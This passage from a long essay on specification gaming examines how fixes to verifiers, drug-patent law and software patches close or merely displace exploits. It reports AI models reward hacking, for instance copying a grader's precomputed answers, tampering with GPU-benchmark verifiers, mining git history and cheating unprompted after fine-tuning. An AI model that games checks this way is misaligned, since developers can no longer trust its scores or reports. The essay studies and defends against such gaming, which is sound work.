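Some of this looks like displacement, though on a smaller scale. The 29 payments averaged $2.85 million and totaled about $83 million, less than half the lowest estimate of what Actavis alone stood to receive. Some probably did reflect saved legal costs, which the Court was willing to accept. The 17 ambiguous settlements are harder to assess because it is unclear from the agreements whether the terms were payments at all.

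### Product-hopping

A brand-name company can also move patients to a slightly different version of a drug, such as a tablet instead of a capsule, before generics of the old version arrive. The generics can still go on sale, but pharmacists generally can't substitute them when a doctor has prescribed the new version. The limit of one stay doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each generic application, and a copy of the new version needs a new application.

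Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would ban product-hopping and payments for delay, but Liu and colleagues report that neither bill had become law as of 2026. It's hard to say whether earlier repairs pushed companies towards product-hopping, because it could have been profitable even when they could still get repeated stays.

### Real rules with their amendments removed

Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, published in June 2026, to test whether a language model would find such loopholes while simply trying to score well. It contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are real rules, including Hatch-Waxman, with later amendments removed. Another 20 are invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those invented regulations in fictional settings such as a magical academy.

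Each round of training works as follows.

1. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters reads the rules, the scoring system and any patches from earlier rounds. It then writes six plans.
2. Gemini 3 Flash plays society. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences from rules that the Qwen model can't see, and calculates a score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. The others earn more the better they score compared with the rest of the group, with a bonus for beating the previous best.
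4. Gemini writes a patch for each successful loophole, and the patch becomes one of the rules for the next round.

After ten rounds, Gemini compared the plans with the real amendments. On average, the Qwen model had found loopholes matching 61.25% of the amendments, without being asked to look for loopholes.

Without training, the same model matched 53.75% when it wrote all 60 plans at once, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The model had probably already read about many of these loopholes. The invented rules partly test for this, but the results are mixed. Training raised the figure from 44.15% to 51.95% on the realistic rules, but the untrained model did better on the fictional versions, with 60.60% against 52.10%. Liu and colleagues think training adds less on the fictional versions because each system centres on its planted loophole, leaving little else to find.

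A single plan can also match many amendments. In the system for airline tickets, one plan matched nine out of ten. It included the familiar trick of booking a connecting flight through the real destination and skipping the last leg, but also ordinary advice such as booking early. Liu and colleagues seem generous in counting its suggestion to compare fuel surcharges as an attack on a gap in how airlines audit them.

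In the Hatch-Waxman system, the patches appeared in roughly historical order. The earliest allowed only one stay, the next ones limited payments for delay, and later ones restricted product-hopping. Liu and colleagues call this a tendency, not a rule. A model released in 2025 could have learned the order from news and legal commentary, so the match is weak evidence that training can predict what legislators will do next.

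### Larger penalties and longer runs

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. In a social-media system, for example, a factor of 20 would raise the penalty for a suspended account from 100 points to 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely reduced the share of historical amendments that the model eventually matched. This is probably because the penalties apply only if the simulator registers a bad outcome, so a plan that never gets the account suspended loses no points, however large the penalty.

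They also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the real rule systems.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans accepted in the last round | Historical amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
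| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

Loopholes kept accumulating throughout, although in three of the systems the best score came within the first dozen or so rounds. Liu and colleagues blame the narrow patches, which addressed a loophole's wording or how it earned points, but not its mechanism. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans used the same mechanisms, reworded to comply with the patches, much as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts.

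The history of payments for delay shows the difference between narrow and broad patches. A rule against paying a rival cash to stay off the market would still let a drug company compensate the rival by promising not to sell a competing generic. A rule against giving the rival anything of value in return for the delay would cover both. If many patches were narrow, the 64 loopholes in the drug-patent system may come from far fewer than 64 weaknesses.

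In the last round, none of the final plans in four of the five systems complied with the patches. The patches may have closed the loopholes, or there may have been so many patches that almost no plan could comply. SocioHack has no honest solver of the kind used in the automated repair of verifiers, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

### How deep a loophole is

Liu and colleagues measure the depth of a loophole in two ways. The static measure is the smallest number of independent patches needed to close it. Repeated stays would have a depth of 1, because one limit was enough. Payments for delay would also have a depth of 1 if a ban on "anything of value" counted as one patch, but they would be deeper if each form of payment needed its own rule. The result depends on how broad a patch can be. Liu and colleagues use Gemini to count the patches, with real amendments to similar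 loopholes as a guide.

The dynamic measure is how long a loophole keeps working as patches accumulate. Liu and colleagues pooled the plans from several search methods, patched the most common loophole in each of five rounds, and had Gemini judge which plans still worked.

The trained model's loopholes needed about the same number of patches as those from an evolutionary search, in which a language model combines and alters plans without any training, but they survived markedly longer. Many of the evolutionary loopholes had looked independent but failed together once the methods shared their patches. This test favours unusual loopholes, though, because it patches the common ones first. A rare loophole that one simple rule would close could outlast a common one that needs several rules.

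### One model as society, judge and legislator

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and labelled which plans matched real amendments. Liu and colleagues checked some of this against human judgement. Gemini's labels matched human labels on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments, and human raters accepted its translation of plans into actions in about 90% of ratings.

They also tested whether the Qwen model had learned Gemini's preferences instead of weaknesses in the rules. When shown two plans and asked which would score higher, it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is some evidence that it hadn't learned Gemini's preferences, but training can shape what a model writes without teaching it to predict its score.

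These checks don't test whether the simulated consequences are realistic or whether the patches are good. Loopholes may have kept appearing partly because Gemini is poor at drafting legislation. Congress closed the repeated-stay loophole with one limit, although it did much worse with payments for delay. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of real-world damage.

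### A general standard instead of more rules

Legislators can also write a standard that covers loopholes nobody has found yet. In 2013, the UK added a general anti-abuse rule to its tax law. The rule lets the tax authority cancel a tax advantage if gaining it was a main purpose of an arrangement and nobody could reasonably regard entering into that arrangement as reasonable. Relevant factors include whether the result fits the policy behind the tax rules, whether the steps were contrived, and whether the arrangement was meant to exploit a shortcoming in those rules.

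In the notation used earlier, most tax rules approximate I with conditions that anyone can check, while this one refers to I more or less directly. It can cover new schemes without another amendment, but two careful advisers may disagree about whether I includes a particular arrangement.

The double use of "reasonable" limits this uncertainty. Even if a judge considers an arrangement unreasonable, it isn't abusive if other people could reasonably disagree. The tax authority also has to prove its case and consult an independent panel first. These safeguards make the law more predictable for ordinary taxpayers, but they also allow avoidance that is aggressive yet defensible, so Parliament still has to amend the specific rules to stop it.

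A verifier built on such a standard would need someone to judge every attempt. Courts can judge each case because few reach them, but a training run may involve thousands of attempts. A language model could judge them instead, although *Gaia2* shows that a system may learn to fool such a judge.

There was a similar trade-off after *Actavis*. The Supreme Court gave no figure for an acceptable payment, so a company can't be sure in advance that its settlement is legal. The FTC's $7 million limit offers more certainty, but companies can also infer from it roughly how much they can pay under the heading of legal costs without attracting attention. The 29 payments in 2016 averaged $2.85 million, so most were probably well below the limit.

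## Telling a repair that closes a gap from one that moves it

A repair usually stops the exploit that prompted it, whether the repair closed part of the gap or only sent the system to another part of it. Rerunning the old exploit therefore can't distinguish the two. The cases so far differ in what happened after the repair and in how people found out.

| Exploit | Change | Did the exploit move? | How anyone knew | Honest behaviour lost |
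|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program returns an empty list | Output must be a rearrangement of the input | No | Proof | None |
| Bicycle circles to collect progress rewards | Bonus that adds up to zero round any loop | No, unless the base reward also pays for loops | Proof | None |
| Insulin policy saves money at the patient's expense | Learned penalty | Possibly: policies got worse with longer training | Comparison with the true reward | Unclear |
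| Robot blocks the request button | Ban on standing there | Yes, to a trolley | Reasoning about the model | Passing in front of the button |
| Robot blocks the request button | People must always still be able to press it infinitely often | Only to almost permanent blocking | Reasoning about the model | None in the example |
| Agent replaces tools that the tests rely on | Grading in a separate sandbox | Partly, to the files it submits | Held-out attackers | None measured |
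| GPU program tampers with the verifier | Two broad bans, one on Python's inspection tools | 61% of one model's attacks worked after researchers relaxed the bans | Honest programs that failed, then held-out attacks | All of it at first |
| GPU program works while the clock isn't counting | Answer checks and new input in every timed run | Yes, to the CPU | Held-out attacker that could read the verifier | None found |
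| Prover submits a proof that Lean silently drops | Checker rechecks the theorem with the kernel | Other people later found bugs in the kernel | Bug reports | None known |
| Drug company obtains repeated 30-month stays | One stay per generic application | Not to further stays, perhaps to product-hopping | Public records | None in the four cases that courts had decided |
| Drug company pays a rival to wait | Courts can examine each payment | Partly, to smaller payments for legal costs | Settlements that companies have to file | Unclear |

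People tend to write up repairs that went wrong in interesting ways, so the proportion of "yes" answers means little. Comparing where each repair acts is more useful.

### Where a repair acts

The ban on standing in front of the button excludes one behaviour that somebody had noticed. A repair like this works if the designer can list every alternative, as in noughts and crosses, or if every exploit the rule still allows scores lower than honest work. Neither condition seems to have held for SocioHack's drug-patent rules.

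A penalty works only if it is large enough and the specification detects the exploit. With SocioHack's larger penalties, the specification probably didn't detect the exploit. PBRR's learned penalties did better, partly because each new round of comparisons could correct the next exploit.

Checking the missing property usually covers more than blocking the exploit that was found. It closed the gap in the sorting case, and a SETA verifier became much harder to fool once it monitored processes directly. The check must also be able to observe the property reliably, which no test inside the container could do in the secure-deletion task.

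Among repairs without a proof, removing the channel an exploit uses has worked best. The separate sandbox disabled a whole class of exploits and had almost no downside, because legitimate solutions don't need to share a container with the tests. Python's inspection tools were also a channel for exploits, but legitimate programs needed them to compile GPU code. The author therefore has to know how legitimate programs use a channel before removing it.

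A proof can cover behaviour that nobody has tried, but only within the model it describes. In the bicycle case, that model leaves out the base reward.

A human judge can reject an exploit that breaks no written rule. This works best when there are few cases and the judge can see what matters, which the people rating the assistive robots often couldn't see.

Thaman measured four kinds of repair on the same tasks, which makes them easier to compare than the cases in the table.

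| Repair | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names, or a code that has to appear in later outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, strict formats and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The two repairs that mainly removed channels did best on their own. If each repair had cut the rate by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, all four together would have left about 1.3%, but they left 0.8%. Displacement could explain the difference, because with only one repair in place, some models may have switched to an exploit that another repair would have stopped. But the difference is small and could have other explanations.

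### Patched flaws that came back

Software security has a large public record of incomplete repairs. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, has examined how many zero-days are close variants of previously known flaws.

Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, counted 6 variants among 24 zero-days, including one that she doubts attackers used. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 among the 18 detected by mid-June 2022. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives 17 of 41, or 41%, for all of 2022. The one-half figure therefore applies only to the first part of 2022, and if both counts for that year used the same definition, the share in the rest of the year was about a third.

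These figures are shares of exploited flaws. A patch that nobody gets past is never counted, so they don't measure how often patches fail. They are consistent with the explanation in Beer (2022) that attackers take the easiest route and will keep reviving known flaws as long as vendors fix them without searching thoroughly for the cause. More recently, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, report 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These totals don't show how many were variants, so we can't tell from them whether vendors have improved.

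Stone calls a patch *correct* if it stops every exploitation of the flaw, and *comprehensive* if it applies the fix everywhere the flaw occurs. A complete patch must be both.

Some patches to Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine neither closed a gap nor moved it. The engine's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, did not track certain variables, so a program could keep using memory that the collector had already freed. One attacker exploited flaws of this type four times between December 2018 and January 2020. Microsoft's patch of September 2019 did not stop the exploit that had prompted it. A second patch, in November, stopped that exploit and also covered a variant that used a different function. In January, another exploit worked by giving names to the variables that the earlier one had reached by number.

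A check can also test the right property in the wrong place. FreeType, a library that draws fonts, rejected images more than 32,767 pixels wide or high. By 2020 it was testing the dimensions after shortening them to 16 bits, which turns 65,537 into 1, so an oversized image could pass. FreeType then reserved memory for the small image and copied in the large one. The repair made it check the dimensions before shortening them.

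Some flaws return because a later change undoes the repair. Stone (2022) traces a flaw in the Safari browser that Apple fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Rerunning old exploits would catch a returning flaw like this one, though it would reveal little about new exploits.

### Making each patch the next target

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) automated the search for variants. One language-model agent, the exploiter, writes a working attack on a known flaw. Another, the patcher, edits the program until the attack fails. The exploiter then attacks the patched program, for up to four rounds, and the final patch must block every attack that worked.

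A separate program judges whether each agent has succeeded. It runs each attack and records the result as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. If an attack fails because the software won't build or the test crashes, the result is inconclusive and the patcher gets no credit for it. Without that third category, a patcher that broke the test would appear to have fixed the flaw. The same program stops the patcher from editing the attacks and the exploiter from weakening the software.

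The researchers tried this on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java software. In 41 runs, the exploiter got past a patch that had blocked the original attack. With three other models, the share of runs with such a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%. These figures may overstate how many bypasses were new. The researchers asked for different attacks, but their automatic check only ruled out repeated commands.

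The exploiter didn't succeed less often in later rounds. It found a bypass in 41% of the runs that reached the first round, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth. The patches may still have helped. Only runs with a fresh bypass went on to the next round, so the later rounds contained the flaws that were hardest to repair. The fourth round also had only eight runs.

Better evidence comes from attacks that the researchers wrote by hand and never showed to the agents. The official fix blocks 324 of these attacks and misses another 66. The table shows the average share that each method's patches blocked.

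| Method | Attacks the official fix blocks | Attacks the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, written from a description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Patch that has to block one working attack | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Patch that also faces up to four rounds of new attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain came from attacking the patched program. These later rounds never lowered a score, but giving the patcher one working attack to block sometimes did. For one flaw, the patcher given an attack concentrated on the route that attack used, and its patch covered fewer routes than the one written from the description alone. The exploiter then found no bypass, so nothing prompted the patcher to broaden its repair.

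The full method cost $2.09 per flaw, and a single patch cost $0.45. For 81 of the 101 flaws, the two scored the same on the attacks that the official fix blocks. The extra cost is easiest to justify where an incomplete repair would do serious harm.

Repeating a repair isn't enough if the target stays the same. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LoopRepair, which revises a patch until it blocks the one or two attacks supplied at the start. When Iranmanesh and colleagues reran LoopRepair, it reported patches for 30 of 40 flaws. Of the 39 cases they could measure, only 10 had a patched program that blocked every hand-written attack the official fix blocks. The two systems start from different information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the target.

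LoopRepair does address another common cause of incomplete patches, which is that many flaws need changes in several separate places. Ye and colleagues found that this was true of 54% and 60% of the flaws in two large collections of security fixes. An author who repairs only the line where the failure appeared will often miss some of the other places.

### Six steps before accepting a repair

One flaw that Iranmanesh and colleagues describe shows how an author could test a repair before accepting it. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder. If an archive contained a file named "../escape.txt", where the two dots mean "one folder up", the library would write it outside that folder. In 2016 the developers required the file's full path to begin with the same characters as the folder's path.

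1. **Name the exploit class.** "File names with two dots" describes the incident. "Files that land outside the chosen folder" describes the class. Naming the class catches a repair aimed at the wrong thing, such as a ban on two dots, which would also reject "photos/../readme.txt", a harmless name that stays inside the folder.

2. **Predict the next exploit before changing anything.** The author should write down something that would pass the planned check and still belong to the class. If the folder is /tmp/x/target, a file in the neighbouring folder /tmp/x/target_EVIL has a path that begins with the same characters. The developers closed this hole more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the folder's name. A prediction catches a check that only approximates the property the author wants. It should also cover other places with the same mistake, like the second copy of a faulty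 test that Lean's developers had to correct.

3. **Attack the changed specification with full knowledge of it.** The attacker should read the new check and the reasons for it, and should rerun the old exploits too. This catches repairs that depend on secrecy, as those to the KernelBench verifiers largely did. Rerunning the old exploits catches patches that never worked, like Microsoft's in September 2019.

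4. **Replay known honest solutions.** This catches over-tightening that affects behaviour people already rely on. An archive may contain an entry for the chosen folder itself, whose path has no slash at the end. The rule about the slash would reject it, so the later fix to plexus-utils makes an explicit exception.

5. **Try a fresh honest solution.** Stored solutions can all share a habit that the repair happens to allow. A new one catches over-tightening that they miss, as it did in the image-classifier task.

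6. **Test with a held-out attacker.** The attacker from step 3 has influenced the repair, so its failure may only mean that the repair suits its habits. A held-out attacker exposed this problem in the weakest version of the hacker-fixer loop, which had stopped too early. Once the author uses a held-out attacker's exploits to make another repair, the next test needs a different attacker.

When an attack succeeds in step 3 or 6, the author should compare it with the class named in step 1. If it belongs to that class, the repair is incomplete and the diagnosis was probably too narrow. The KernelBench program that moved its work to the CPU is an example if the class is "work that the clock doesn't count". If the attack uses a different weakness, the repair may have worked, and the author has a new incident to deal with. This happened with the separate sandbox, where the remaining attacks came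 through the submitted files.

The comparison only works if the author wrote the class down beforehand. An author who defines it afterwards is tempted to define it as exactly the exploits that the repair stopped.

A person may still need to read a repair that passes every automated test. When GPT-5.6 Luna did the repairs, Iranmanesh and colleagues' reviewers rejected 26 patches that had passed all the automated checks. The reviewers looked for problems such as unintended changes to what the program does, deleted tests and new security risks.

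### When repairing the specification isn't enough

Thaman measured an 87.7% reduction in exploits, which is a good reason to repair the specification first. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. It found a file of precomputed answers, meant for the grader, and copied them. When it could not access that file, it did the search properly. Hardening works well here because the model is able to do the task honestly, and without the shortcut that is its best option.

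The advantage shrinks as honest work gets harder. Thaman also gave the models versions of the tasks with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although an increase as small as 1.8 points in a single model could be chance.

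Thaman claims only that hardening reduces the exploits current models use, and expects diminishing returns as models improve. The automated rules that counted exploits might also miss new kinds of exploit. So the 87.7% figure is much weaker evidence about a stronger model trained against the repaired tasks.

A model that has already learned to cheat may need more than a better verifier. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

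Both models could use types of exploits missing from their fine-tuning examples, but only GPT-OSS often did so unprompted. If a model like GPT-OSS has learned to cheat from one faulty verifier, repairing that verifier may leave its general tendency to cheat intact. It would then be safer to train a version from before the model learned to cheat on the repaired task than to continue with the current one. This is inferred from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may produce different habits. EleutherAI also put hints in the problems from which the exploits could be deduced, so the 35% figure doesn't predict how often a model would find a gap without help.

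Models like these could also be useful as attackers in step 3. Fine-tuning mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so they would test a repair more thoroughly but might not search much more widely.

Changing the incentives is the better response when honest work can't earn the reward. Suppose a task depends on a missing file. An honest attempt scores 0, so any exploit that scores more than 0 is attractive, and each repair removes only one exploit. Letting the system report that the task is impossible, and rewarding correct reports, gives it an honest way to score above 0 and shows the developers which tasks are broken. The same applies when the verifier is wrong, for instance when it rejects a correct answer for not following an undocumented format.

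Rewarding a system for its reports encourages it to make false ones. One way to discourage this is to have the system state the probability q that a reviewer will uphold its report, and to subtract (q − o)² from its reward, where o is 1 if the reviewer upholds the report and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is 30%, a system that says 30% loses 0.21 on average, while one that exaggerates and says 90% loses 0.57. But a system could avoid the loss by never reporting anything, so the developers would also need to include some tasks they know to be impossible and penalise the system if it doesn't report them.

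A developer could also reward a system for admitting afterwards that it had cheated. But that reward must not reinforce the system's behaviour during the task, or the system will learn to cheat so that it has something to admit.

These schemes still need a reviewer to decide which reports and admissions are true, and the reviewer's rules are another specification with its own gap. But the reviewer can ask for specific evidence, such as the name of the missing file, which is often much easier to check than the original task. The schemes have far less experimental support than hardening does, so it makes sense to add them to a repaired verifier rather than use them instead of one.

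## What a refinement history says about the specification

An author can test a single repair before accepting it, but judging the whole specification requires a record of many repairs. That record is hard to interpret because twenty repaired exploits may mean that few are left, or that the author designed the specification badly and will have to keep repairing it.

The number of incidents means little unless the reader knows how hard people looked for exploits. If a verifier had twelve incidents in 400 attempts last quarter and three in 100 this quarter, attackers succeeded 3% of the time in both, so the verifier has not improved. A usable history therefore needs to record the attackers and their effort as well as the repairs. The table shows a possible entry for one repair in the first KernelBench study.

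| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Incident | A GPU program used Python's inspection tools to find the verifier's variables |
| Exploit class | Submitted code can reach the verifier's data while both are running |
| Attacker and effort | Gemini 3 Flash, up to three attempts per round, able to read the verifier for most of the run |
| Change | Disable the inspection tools |
| Honest solutions lost | Programs that compile custom GPU code with PyTorch's standard function |
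| Later recurrences | The over-strict ban came back from the shared pool after the fixer had narrowed it |

Authors are most likely to leave the last two rows blank, because nobody knows the answers on the day of the repair and somebody has to come back later to fill them in.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that the designers of a reinforcement-learning system would have to keep returning to. They would use its change log to revisit the specification if the system "hacks" its domain. They would also list the features and reward metrics they had considered and rejected, which could stop a later author from restoring a metric that was dropped for good reason.

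Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a six-section template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. In one entry, designers describe earlier cases of reward hacking in the same domain and how the current system avoids them. In another, they list what they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why. The last section contains a schedule for revisiting the report, the events that should trigger an earlier revision, and a record of when and why each update happened.

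Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve with user feedback. The exercise raised the question of which outputs would make the designers take it offline, which is much easier to answer honestly before an incident than after one.

The template has no specific question about how many attacks failed or how many honest solutions a change rejected, so an author would need to add both counts. The worked examples also don't test whether keeping a reward report leads to better repairs.

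### Signals with more than one explanation

Incidents can become rarer because the specification is better or because the search is weaker. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude only that this particular search has failed when the exploiter in their system finds no further attack. They also identified 14 gaps that official security fixes left open and developers closed later, up to nine and a half years after the original fix. A developer who took a long quiet period as proof that one of these fixes was complete would have been wrong.

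If incidents keep coming from the same exploit class, each repair may have fixed only one example of it. A later change may instead have undone a good repair, as happened with the Safari flaw, or the class may be so broad ("the agent cheated") that almost any incident fits. Rerunning the old exploit on each past version will show whether a repair ever worked and, if so, when it stopped working.

A growing list of exceptions can be reasonable, because the intent itself may have exceptions. For example, the later fix to plexus-utils needed an exception for the chosen folder itself. The list is more worrying if it grows after every incident and nobody can say what the items have in common.

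Some repairs undo earlier ones, which may restore honest solutions, reopen a gap, or both. In the first KernelBench study, relaxing two defences did both at iteration 5, but at iteration 8 it restored honest solutions without reopening a gap. An author can tell which has happened by replaying the old attacks and the honest solutions.

A burst of incidents after the release of a new model may also mean either that the model is better at finding exploits or that it is more willing to use them. To tell which, the author can instruct both the old and the new model to attack the same version of the specification, with the same number of attempts. If the old model finds the exploits too, it probably had the ability all along.

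### Estimating what nobody has found

In the first study, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49 attacks without hints beat the final KernelBench verifier. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 49 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁹. This falls to 5% when p is 5.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answer. A bound below 1% would require 299 attacks with no successes.

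In their audit of command-line benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 tasks in which a model acting as judge had found a hack, and they found no false alarms, another zero out of 49. If those tasks were typical, up to 6% of all 409 supposedly hackable tasks, or about 24, could still be false alarms. That would explain less than a third of the difference between their count and the 331 tasks in the April study. But they checked the first 49 tasks rather than a random 49, so even the 6% is uncertain.

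When some attacks succeed, the author also wants to know how many exploit classes nobody has seen. Software testers face a similar problem when they fuzz a program, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies to fuzzing the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In a refinement history, each incident corresponds to a captured insect and each exploit class to a species.

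Suppose a history contains 40 incidents in 12 classes. Five classes have occurred once, two have occurred twice, and the other five more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is

f₁/n = 5/40, or 1 in 8,

where f₁ is the number of classes seen once and n is the number of incidents. To see why this makes sense, remove one incident from the record and check whether its class appears among the other 39. If you do this for each incident in turn, the class will be missing exactly five times.

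With only 40 incidents, the estimate of 12.5% is a rough guide. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/n, which for 40 incidents guarantees only that the typical error is below 16 percentage points, a bound larger than the estimate itself. According to *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), the estimate's bias also depends strongly on the probability of the rarest class.

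Good–Turing gives the combined probability of all the unseen classes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) deals with estimating the probability of each one, which matters for planning repairs. If one overlooked class accounts for the whole 1 in 8, a single repair could remove it, but if fifty rare classes share it, the specification's author has much more work to do.

To estimate how many classes are missing, Böhme uses a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. If f₂ is the number of classes seen twice, the number of unseen classes is at least about

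f̂₀ = ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂) = (39/40) · 25/4 ≈ 6.

The formula uses rare classes because common ones provide almost no information about what is missing. If many classes have turned up once and few have turned up twice, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all.

The author can also draw a growth curve of classes found against incidents. If S(n) is the number of classes found after n incidents, the expected number after m more is

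S(n + m) = S(n) + f̂₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁/(n·f̂₀ + f₁))ᵐ].

For the next 40 incidents, this predicts between three and four new classes. By then the chance that another incident belongs to a new class would fall from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 18. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the sample size, which would be 80 incidents here.

All these figures depend on how the author sorts incidents into classes. If the author decides that two of the classes seen once are the same weakness, three classes will have occurred once and three twice. The estimated chance of a new class then falls from 12.5% to 7.5%, and the estimated number of unseen classes falls from 6 to about 1.5, even though nobody has repaired anything.

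### Attackers that learn and specifications that change

The calculations are valid only if each class keeps roughly the same chance of turning up. An attacker that learns from its successes violates this condition. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL, which keeps inputs that reach new parts of a program and varies them, on an image-handling library. Just before six hours, the number of different paths it had taken through the program seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then it found a way into code it had not reached before, and after a week it had taken 5,392 paths.

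Böhme argues that this bias fades, because AFL makes fewer discoveries over time and so changes its behaviour less. A language model in training may not settle in the same way, since training makes it repeat whatever earned a reward. If the next 40 incidents in the example all used one familiar exploit, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 1 in 8 to 1 in 16, even though the attacker had explored nothing new.

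An attacker told to find something different each time causes the opposite problem, because every class then occurs once and the estimate stays at 100%. For this reason, Böhme excludes testing tools that try to take a new path with every input.

Repairs also distort the figures, because a repaired class can no longer produce incidents but its old incidents still count towards n. Suppose repairs have closed the classes behind 30 of the 40 incidents, and all five classes seen once are still open. Only ten incidents still apply to the current specification, so the chance that the next one is new is 5 in 10, not 5 in 40. This assumes that the attacker keeps choosing among the remaining exploits in the same proportions, which displacement makes unlikely.

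Finally, the estimates cover only exploits the attacker can reach. Böhme notes that a survey of the world's rain forests would miss many species if it never visited Madagascar. Similarly, an attacker who can read a verifier's code may be able to reach a group of exploits that an attacker without access to the code cannot.

To use the estimators sensibly, an author should stop changing the specification and have one attacker make a fixed number of attempts, each without memory of the earlier ones. The count has to restart after each repair. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the estimated chance of a new discovery as a measure of residual risk. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) argues that researchers still need to check how reliable these estimates are even in ordinary fuzzing, where they can inform the decision to stop.

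### Two curves for Terminal Bench

Zeng and colleagues' Terminal Bench results meet several of these conditions, because fresh copies of Claude Opus 5 attacked a frozen version of the verifiers each time. The table gives the percentages as numbers of successful attacks out of 306.

| Iteration | Without access to the verifier | With access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 (30.1%) | 294 (96.1%) |
| 2 | 56 (18.3%) | 235 (76.8%) |
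| 5 | 40 (13.1%) | 223 (72.9%) |
| 10 | 39 (12.7%) | 205 (67.0%) |
| 15 | 37 (12.1%) | 193 (63.1%) |

The loop was still closing parts of the gap after iteration 5, but Opus 5 couldn't find those parts without access to the code. Over the next ten iterations, the number of successful attacks fell by another 30 with access, but by only three without it, which could easily be chance. An author who saw only the attacks without access would probably conclude at iteration 5 that further refinement was unnecessary.

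Access also made more difference as the repairs accumulated. Attacks with access succeeded about three times as often as those without at iteration 0, and about five times as often by iteration 15. The loop seems to have been better at removing exploits that an attacker could guess than exploits that could only be found by reading the code. At the end, Opus 5 with access could still beat 73 of the 102 tasks at least once.

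A curve fitted to the last column is an unreliable guide to how many more iterations the verifiers need. Böhme warns that different curves can fit the same data equally well and lead to very different predictions. For example, a straight line and a power curve (a common choice for reliability growth) can both be drawn through the results with access at iterations 2 and 15, and both come within three percentage points of the measurements at iterations 5 and 10. The straight line predicts that halving the final success rate would take about 30 more iterations, while the power curve predicts about 18,000.

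### Deciding when to stop

The October version of the loop labels a task robust after three failed attacks only if the loop has accepted at least one repair and no attack on the task's current version has earned the target reward. Even then, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate after three failures is 63%.

Repeating the test makes the label weaker still. Suppose a hacker succeeds in half its attempts, and a fixer's repairs pass every check but don't lower that rate. The chance of three failures in any one iteration is only 1 in 8, but over 15 iterations the loop has a more than 80% chance of labeling the verifier robust.

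The rule is reasonable for deciding when to stop using a particular hacker. An author who wants to make a claim about the specification needs a stricter rule, with the number of attempts fixed in advance and a held-out attacker. If 59 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on that attacker's success rate per attempt is just below 5%. If one succeeds and the author makes another repair, the earlier failures don't count toward a bound for the repaired specification.

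The author may also decide that further repairs aren't worth the money. The last five Terminal Bench iterations stopped 12 more attacks made with access to the tests and 2 more made without it. That may be worth paying for if the tests are public, but probably isn't if agents will never see them.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether language models can solve real programming problems. A model gets a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and its changes count as working if they pass the tests from the developers' fix. The benchmark has had three kinds of faults, which need different remedies.

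- **Gaming.** Zeng and colleagues mention that agents retrieved answers from a project's git history, the stored record of its changes. A report of this loophole dates from September 2025. Removing the later changes from the agent's copy closes this route without altering the tests.
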